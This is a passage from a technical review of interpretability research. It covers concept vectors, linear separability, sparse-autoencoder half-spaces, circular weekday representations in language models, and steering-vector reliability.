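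Their own medical example used a flat boundary. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and tested whether its 100-unit last hidden layer encoded the five grades that doctors use. For each grade, they fitted a support vector machine with a linear kernel to 250 patients with that grade and 250 without it. These classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on new patients.

### Regions can memorise classes

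A kernel classifier can reach high accuracy on a concept that the layer does not represent. If each class forms a tight cluster, every grouping of classes satisfies the smoothness assumption, including meaningless ones such as "tiger or cow", and the classifier only has to learn which clusters have the label. High accuracy on stripes then shows that the layer separates the species, which is already known, but not that it represents stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested significance by shuffling the labels of individual examples. This gives examples in the same cluster different labels, so the test cannot rule out that the classifier only learned which clusters have the label. Assigning the concept label to random whole classes would be a better control.

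An analyst can also test a classifier on classes left out of the fitting. In the original square, the analyst might fit a classifier to tigers and lions only and test it on zebras and cows. A linear classifier learns to label animals with a positive second entry as striped, so it gets every zebra and cow wrong. A Gaussian kernel classifier also fails, because zebras are closer to lions than to tigers. Both classifiers succeed when zebras and cows are swapped. Passing this test is evidence that the representation of stripes extends beyond the classes in the examples. With vectors, the analyst can also compare the direction from lions to tigers with the direction from cows to zebras. Their cosine is −1 in the original square and 1 in the swapped one.

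### Contrasting two named concepts

Walker thinks linear separability is not a problem in most cases. The concepts people study usually matter for the network's task, and overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable weights than the task requires, usually learn to separate what matters. To make separability more likely, Walker contrasts two named concepts instead of one concept with everything else. In the square, stripes can't be linearly separated from plain coats, but tigers can be separated from cows, lions or zebras.

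Walker also proposes a different vector for such contrasts, the concept boundary vector. An algorithm looks for pairs of embeddings on opposite sides of the boundary, roughly by matching examples of each concept with their nearest neighbours from the other. The difference between the two embeddings in a pair, divided by its length, is a local normal to the boundary. The vector is fitted to have a high average cosine with all these normals. The normals all point the same way if the boundary is flat and each pair lies directly across it, but on a curved boundary they differ and the vector is a compromise between them.

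The main experiment used a small MNIST network with a 64-dimensional layer and treated each digit as a concept. For almost every ordered pair of digits, a step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's logit and lowered the source digit's logit faster than a step along an ordinary CAV. This shows that boundary vectors change the output effectively. It is weaker evidence that they represent the concept better, because the vector that changes a logit fastest is the logit's own gradient, which is computed without concept examples.

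Walker then tested whether complicated boundaries make concept vectors less effective. To measure complexity, Walker used a method from topology in which a ball grows around each embedding near the boundary, and the balls merge into larger groups as they grow. The total of how long the separate groups last is higher when the boundary points are more scattered. Across pairs of digits, concept vectors tended to have a smaller effect on the target logit when complexity was higher. The correlation was significant at the 5% level for both kinds of vector and stronger for boundary vectors. The significance may be overstated because the pairs share digits and so are not independent.

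This result partly supports the critics of single vectors. Even where a hyperplane separates two digits, one vector has less influence if the boundary between them is complicated. Walker also found that vectors usually had more influence when a concept's embeddings were more uniform. One possible reason Walker lists for irregular embeddings is a distinct sub-concept. Tigers and zebras would be sub-concepts of "striped".

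The experiments do not test the striped-animals argument because every concept was one of the network's own classes. Walker also used only images that the network classified correctly. If the layer feeds directly into the logits, this choice alone guarantees that a hyperplane separates each pair of digits. A second experiment, on a vision transformer that classifies ten kinds of object, has the same limitation. The linear classifiers' loss fell from layer to layer, so the network made its classes easier to separate.

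### Isolating a concept with several half-spaces

Using several hyperplanes at once is a compromise between a single hyperplane and a kernel. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Each number is the activation of one neuron. In the standard version, a neuron is active when a weighted sum of the embedding's entries exceeds a threshold, so its active region is one side of a hyperplane, called a half-space.

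One half-space can isolate a concept only if the convex hull of the embeddings with the concept does not intersect the hull of those without it. Zhang and colleagues prove that several half-spaces together can isolate it under a weaker condition, which for finite sets is that no embedding without the concept lies inside the hull of those with it. The two hulls may still intersect.

A hyperplane can separate any embedding outside the concept's hull from the whole hull. If every embedding without the concept lies outside the hull, using one such hyperplane for each excludes them all. Conversely, a half-space that contains two points also contains the segment between them, and the same is true of an overlap of half-spaces. Any overlap that contains all the concept's embeddings therefore contains their entire hull.

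In the square, two half-spaces are enough. The conditions z₁ − z₂ < 1 and z₂ − z₁ < 1 define a diagonal band that contains the tigers and zebras but not the lions and cows. If the data also included donkeys at (0, 0), the band would contain them, and so would any other overlap of half-spaces containing both tigers and zebras.

| Boundary | Condition for separating finite sets | Square | Square with donkeys |
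|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperplane | The hulls do not meet | No | No |
| Several half-spaces | No plain embedding lies in the striped hull | Yes | No |
| Gaussian kernel | No embedding belongs to both sets | Yes | Yes |

The band still does not provide a concept vector, because the shortest routes into it from its two sides point in opposite directions. A lion enters the band by crossing the line z₁ − z₂ = 1, and a cow enters it by crossing z₂ − z₁ = 1. Several half-spaces can therefore detect stripes together without defining a single direction for "more stripes".

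Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on eight artificial clusters in two dimensions. For a cluster at the edge, one neuron gave a perfect F1 score. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single neuron gave an F1 score of 0.405, and a combination of seven neurons that all had to be active gave 0.887. These are the best results from ten training runs.

Another type of autoencoder keeps only the K most active neurons for each input. One of its neurons can respond to two separate clusters but not to the points between them, which a half-space cannot do. For example, suppose three neurons compute 1, x + 2 and 2 − x from a single number x, and the two highest stay active. The first neuron is then active at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0. On the surrounded cluster, three neurons of this type reached an F1 score of 0.958.

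### Separability in image and text embeddings

Zhang and colleagues also measured separability in real embeddings. They used embeddings from the image model DINOv3 for photographs in ten Imagenette classes, and embeddings from an OpenAI text model for sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. For each pair of classes, they fitted a linear support vector machine with a very small penalty on large weights, then reduced the penalty until the number of errors stopped changing. Zero errors mean that the two classes' hulls do not meet. They then repeated the test for each class against all the others combined.

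Separating a class from all the others with a single hyperplane is a stricter test than separating it from each other class in turn. If a class passes only the pairwise tests, the intersection of the half-spaces from those tests still isolates it. For ten classes, this takes at most nine half-spaces per class.

On Imagenette, one hyperplane was almost enough to separate some classes from the other nine. Tench, a kind of fish, was the easiest, with an error of about 0.00001, and chain saw was the hardest. Linear classifiers reached an F1 score of about 0.998. The embeddings have 768 entries and the dataset has more than ten thousand images, so random labels would not be separable like this. The figures come from the same images that the classifiers were fitted to, so they don't measure performance on new photographs.

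On Yelp, one-star sentences were the easiest to separate and four-star sentences the hardest. Some overlap is unavoidable because each sentence takes the rating of its whole review. If "The food was good" appears in both a three-star and a four-star review, it has the same embedding in both classes, so no boundary, linear or nonlinear, can separate the two occurrences.

A concept that takes several autoencoder neurons to detect is not necessarily spread over several clusters. In one autoencoder, using five neurons raised the F1 score for tench from 0.446 to 0.768, although a single hyperplane separates tench almost perfectly in the original embeddings. The autoencoder had not learned a neuron with that hyperplane. To find out whether a concept itself requires several boundaries, an analyst should fit classifiers to the original embeddings and test both the classes and concepts that cut across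 them.

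## Circular, graded and unevenly expressed concepts in language models

A language model computes an embedding for every token at every layer, so an analyst can fit concept vectors to these embeddings, as with an image classifier. Researchers often justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features (properties of the input) as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022.

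The survey distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis. In the strong form, every feature that a network uses is a direction, so a single counterexample refutes it. In the weak form, only some features are directions. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should be about one named model, layer, feature and dataset. Researchers should also state whether the claim concerns what the layer encodes or what the network uses.

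How a feature is defined can affect how accurately a linear probe detects it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62% to 75% accuracy, but the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

Linear separability is a different property, because it only requires a boundary. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the hypothesis as

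z ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + …,

where ρ_j is the value of feature j and w_j is its direction. A feature can have a direction in this sum without being separable. Suppose z = ρ₁ − ρ₂, where each value is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. An input with both features then has the same embedding as an input with neither. The day of the week shows the converse: a boundary can pick out each day, even though no single direction encodes which day it is.

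### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius one, in calendar order. If v points from the centre to Friday, the concept scores are:

| Day | Angle from Friday | Concept score v·z |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0° | 1 |
| Thursday, Saturday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Sunday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Tuesday, Monday | 154° | −0.90 |

Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates Friday from the other days. A line can also separate any run of consecutive days. For example, Saturday and Sunday each score 0.90 on a vector pointing midway between them, while every other day scores at most 0.22.

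If the days of the week lie in order on a circle, no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on each side form one unbroken run. Of the 128 ways to label the seven days, 44 are separable, which matches Cover's formula for seven points in a plane. As with the animal species in the previous section, this limit can disappear if the days also differ in other dimensions.

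On the circle, Thursday's score of 0.62 for "Friday" shows only that the two days are adjacent in the calendar, not that Thursday is 62% Friday. The circle has two dimensions, but an exact readout of all seven days, with only scores of 1 and 0, would need at least six, according to a theorem in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*. The same preprint likewise found that most of the properties it tested in the word embeddings GloVe and word2vec were separable but that none had an exact readout.

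There is also no single direction for "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero because they return to the start. Subtracting the average embedding of all seven days from the average embedding of the days that follow them therefore gives the zero vector.

### Evidence that language models use the circle

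Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They took the vectors that sparse autoencoders had learned from each model, grouped similar ones and rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time. They then looked for groups that did not split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. In both models, days and months appeared in calendar order around circles.

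Each circle lies in a plane whose two coordinates are weighted sums of the embedding's entries. Engels and colleagues therefore call the circle non-linear only in the sense that it needs more than one dimension. The circle refutes the strong hypothesis if that hypothesis requires every feature to have a single direction, but not if it allows a feature to occupy a plane.

Models were tested on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to see whether they use the circle of weekdays. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has this circle but answered only eight correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

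They then changed the day represented inside Mistral and Llama. They fitted a linear map from the embedding to the circle, moved the embedding to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole embedding. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mostly on the angle. This is strong evidence that the models use the plane for this task.

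Prieto and colleagues show that a circle can also arise from features that each have their own direction. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of Wikipedia, and trained an autoencoder to compress each record into 1,000 numbers. Neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, and the autoencoder's vectors for the twelve months formed a circle along their two main directions of variation.

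A linear decoder recovered which months a passage mentioned, explaining 98% of the variance. Two dimensions are too few for this, so the months must also differ outside the plane in which they form a circle. A plot of the two main directions can hide the differences that let the decoder identify each month separately.

A second explanation is that a network encodes the two coordinates as numbers because its task requires them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. Linear probes explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities left out of the fitting. Keeping only these coordinates in the embeddings reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

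Mistral's calculations with days look more like this second case, since the angle determines the answer. The autoencoder experiments show how such a circle could form without the task, but not how it formed in Mistral.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circular arrangement of the days of the week suggests that the points between two days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in more detail, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

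They drew a smooth curve through the average embeddings of the seven days and moved embeddings along it in layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Moving the embeddings in layer 28, close to the output, changed the output more smoothly, so earlier reports of smooth changes may reflect the choice of layer.

Clock times shifted an embedding by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long step outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. The angle is therefore not a graded score for time of day. This may be specific to weekdays, which are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts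 such as colour for future work.

The distance from the centre carries graded information. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty about the day moved embeddings towards the centre rather than around the circle. The radius was 21% to 27% smaller when both days were equally likely than when the sentence indicated a single day.

Projecting the embeddings onto the plane and then dividing each projection by its length would erase this difference, which carries information about uncertainty. Normalising each whole embedding before projecting it may preserve the difference, because this keeps the ratio between the part in the plane and the rest of the embedding.

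Embeddings of the same day are also more scattered in ordinary text. In tens of thousands of web excerpts, they typically lay 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average. The margin around Friday in the idealised circle above is 0.19 times the radius, so within the plane alone many embeddings would fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

Most of this scatter comes from context that shifts the embeddings of all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven day names into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven embeddings from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius and left seven clear clusters. Subtracting a single average across all excerpts would not do this, because the shift differs between excerpts.

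### Position stored as magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe a clearer exception to the strong hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running embedding, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, and used magnitude to record its position:

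z ≈ s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …,

where e_j is the vector of the token in position j and s_j is the scale for that position. The first token has the largest scale, so it dominates and the network outputs it first. The network then receives that token as input and removes its contribution, which leaves the second token dominant.

Suppose the tokens A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two positions have scales of 1 and 0.5. (In the trained networks, the scale can differ between entries.)

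| Sequence | Embedding z | z divided by its length |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| BA | (0.5, 1) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| BB | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1) |

The line z₁ = z₂ separates sequences that start with A from those that start with B. The four embeddings lie on a straight line in the order of the table, so sequences ending in A alternate with sequences ending in B. No line can therefore separate the sequences by their second token, even though the embedding identifies the whole sequence.

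Normalising does not make the second token separable, because the embeddings still alternate along an arc. It also loses information about the sequence's length. For example, the sequences A and AA both have the embedding (1, 0) after normalising.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one token in a trained network's final embedding and checked whether the network then produced the intended sequence. They compared two methods. One assumed that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. The other added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position.

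| Entries in the embedding | Separate subspaces | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The largest networks had room to give each position its own subspace. The scaled vectors also worked there, so their success alone does not rule out a linear representation. But in the networks with 64 entries, only the scaled vectors worked.

Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear one could read the whole sequence from the final embedding in these small networks, but a probe designed to remove one token at a time was about 98% accurate. Low accuracy from both ordinary kinds of probe therefore does not prove that a layer lacks the information. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could store information in a similar way, but they did not test this.

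### Concepts visible in only a few tokens

When a photograph contains a car, most of the tokens that cover the car can still have unremarkable scores for the concept "car". Goldberg and colleagues measured this in transformers that process images, text or both. For each concept, they compared the scores of tokens labelled with the concept to those of tokens from inputs without it. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the labelled tokens, on average, scored above the 98th percentile of the other group. But most images with the concept contained at least one token above that level.

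They explain this pattern with an attention head, a part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. If the head reads and writes along the concept vector, the score s_i of token i changes to

s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j,

where λ is a positive constant and the weights α_ij add up to 1 for each i. A high-scoring token gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so its own score rises further. Gaps between the highest scores can thus grow faster than gaps between ordinary ones. After many repetitions, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences disappear, but real models have too few layers to reach that stage.

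The most reliable way to detect a concept in a whole input was to use only the input's highest-scoring token. In Llama 3.2 11B Vision, this gave an F1 score of 0.83 on COCO photographs, compared with 0.67 for the average score over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. On emotions in text, the same three methods scored 0.45, 0.28 and 0.25. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of the labelled tokens exceeded.

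The threshold is this high partly because the method takes a maximum over tokens. If each token without the concept has a 2% chance of exceeding a threshold, an image with 100 such tokens has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tokens are independent. Some of the overlap may also come from the labels, because a passage marked as joyful can contain words that express no joy.

For individual tokens, no threshold separates the two groups, and a low score on part of a car does not mean that the part is less of a car. The concept is easier to detect in whole inputs, but the detection rule is no longer a single hyperplane, because it accepts an input if any of its tokens crosses the boundary. These measurements do not test whether a step along the vector means "more car".

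### Separation as a predictor of steering

Steering tests the meaning of a direction more directly. It adds a multiple of a concept vector to a model's embeddings as the model generates text, taking a larger version of the small step used in conceptual sensitivity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why this works for some behaviours and not others, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the difference between the average embeddings of answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not.

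Steering was more reliable when the two groups of embeddings were better separated along the vector, and also when the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. If a large set of differences, each scaled to length one, has an average pairwise cosine of c, their average cosine with the concept vector is about √c. With c = 0.09, this is 0.3, so the typical difference points more than 70 degrees away from the concept vector.

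When separation along a vector is poor, the vector also tends to lack a consistent meaning, because the same step along it affects different inputs differently. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours. This is plausible, but poor separation can also result from a badly fitted vector. Braun also found that vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a vector is useful, but not that it is the only direction for the concept.

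### Good separation with an unstable direction

The vectors for 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features* show how much earlier separation can succeed than the direction settles. The study varied the number of stories for each of a concept's two opposite poles and tested the vectors on new stories. Ranges in the table cover three models:

| Stories per pole | Area under the ROC curve | Cosine between two independent vectors |
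|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories, the vector already ranked most new stories correctly, but a second set of eight produced a vector 62 to 67 degrees away. A simple model of sampling noise explains the improvement. If each vector is the true direction plus independent noise whose squared length shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the cosine between two such vectors is

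1/(1 + k/N),

where N is the number of stories per pole and k measures the noise. The cosines at N = 8 give a k between about 9 and 12.5, which predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at N = 128, just as the study found. The cosine of each vector with the true direction is the square root of the cosine between the two. With eight stories, each vector was therefore still about 47 to 51 degrees from the direction that more stories would give.

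Separation held across different kinds of story. When the study left out a language, a genre or one of the two models that wrote the stories, the median area for the omitted group was at least 0.993. But all the stories were synthetic, and the study averaged the embeddings over each story, which removes much of the variation between tokens that Goldberg and colleagues observed.

The study searched real conversations and web pages for the texts with the most extreme cosines and used another language model to check them. It found at least one confirmed example for every concept in every model family. This shows that searching for the highest scores can find examples of a concept, but it doesn't show how well a threshold separates ordinary texts.

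The study also steered three models with the vectors. The answers were rated from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant and writing fluently, and their combined scores averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at the best settings. With enough stories, then, the concepts are reasonably separable and the directions represent them reasonably well. But the cosines do not provide a common graded scale, because their typical value and spread can differ between concepts. To compare several concepts, the study usually had to subtract each one's average cosine and divide by its standard deviation.

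### Mathematical concepts and asymmetric relations

Mathematical concepts have exact relations, so they allow a stricter test of meaning. For example, every group is a monoid, but not every monoid is a group. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts in four language models. Each vector was the average embedding of texts about one concept minus the average over all concepts.

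Across the better layers, the concept vectors recognised texts about a concept with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 to 0.79. Simple statistics of the words in the same texts reached 0.98. Among texts with similar word statistics, the vectors' score fell to 0.59 to 0.64, still slightly better than chance, so much of what they detect is vocabulary.

Texts about a structure should also score higher on a broader structure that includes it than on an unrelated one. When Gangloff compared pairs of structures equally far apart in a graph of definitions, the texts did so in only 49% to 55% of comparisons. The scores also did not reliably show which of two related structures was broader.

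The geometry explains part of this failure. Let m_a and m_b be the vectors for the concepts a and b before normalising. The average score of texts about a on concept b, relative to the score of b's own texts, is essentially

(m_a·m_b)/‖m_b‖².

Swapping the concepts changes only the denominator, to ‖m_a‖². When the dot product is positive, the test of direction therefore depends only on which vector is longer. Normalising both vectors removes this difference, because cosine similarity is symmetric. The cosine between "group" and "monoid" can therefore show that the two are related, but not which one includes the other.

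The vectors also failed to separate instances of a concept from non-instances. The integers under addition form an abelian group, in which the order of the terms doesn't matter, while the symmetric group S₃ is not abelian. Yet texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers. Across structures, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.44 to 0.67.

The models did represent this information. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures left out of training. The probe distinguished true statements from near misses, such as S₃ being an abelian group, with an area under the curve of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. It found one direction for whether a statement is true, shared by all the structures.

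Choosing different examples also improved the concept vectors. Gangloff took questions such as "Is x a c?" and read the embedding at the name of the object x. Each concept vector was the average embedding for objects that are instances of c minus the average for objects that are not. On new objects, these vectors reached areas of 0.82 to 0.89. Because they were still differences of averages, a single direction could capture much of what "abelian group" means when the examples contrasted abelian groups with other objects, rather than texts about one topic with texts about others.
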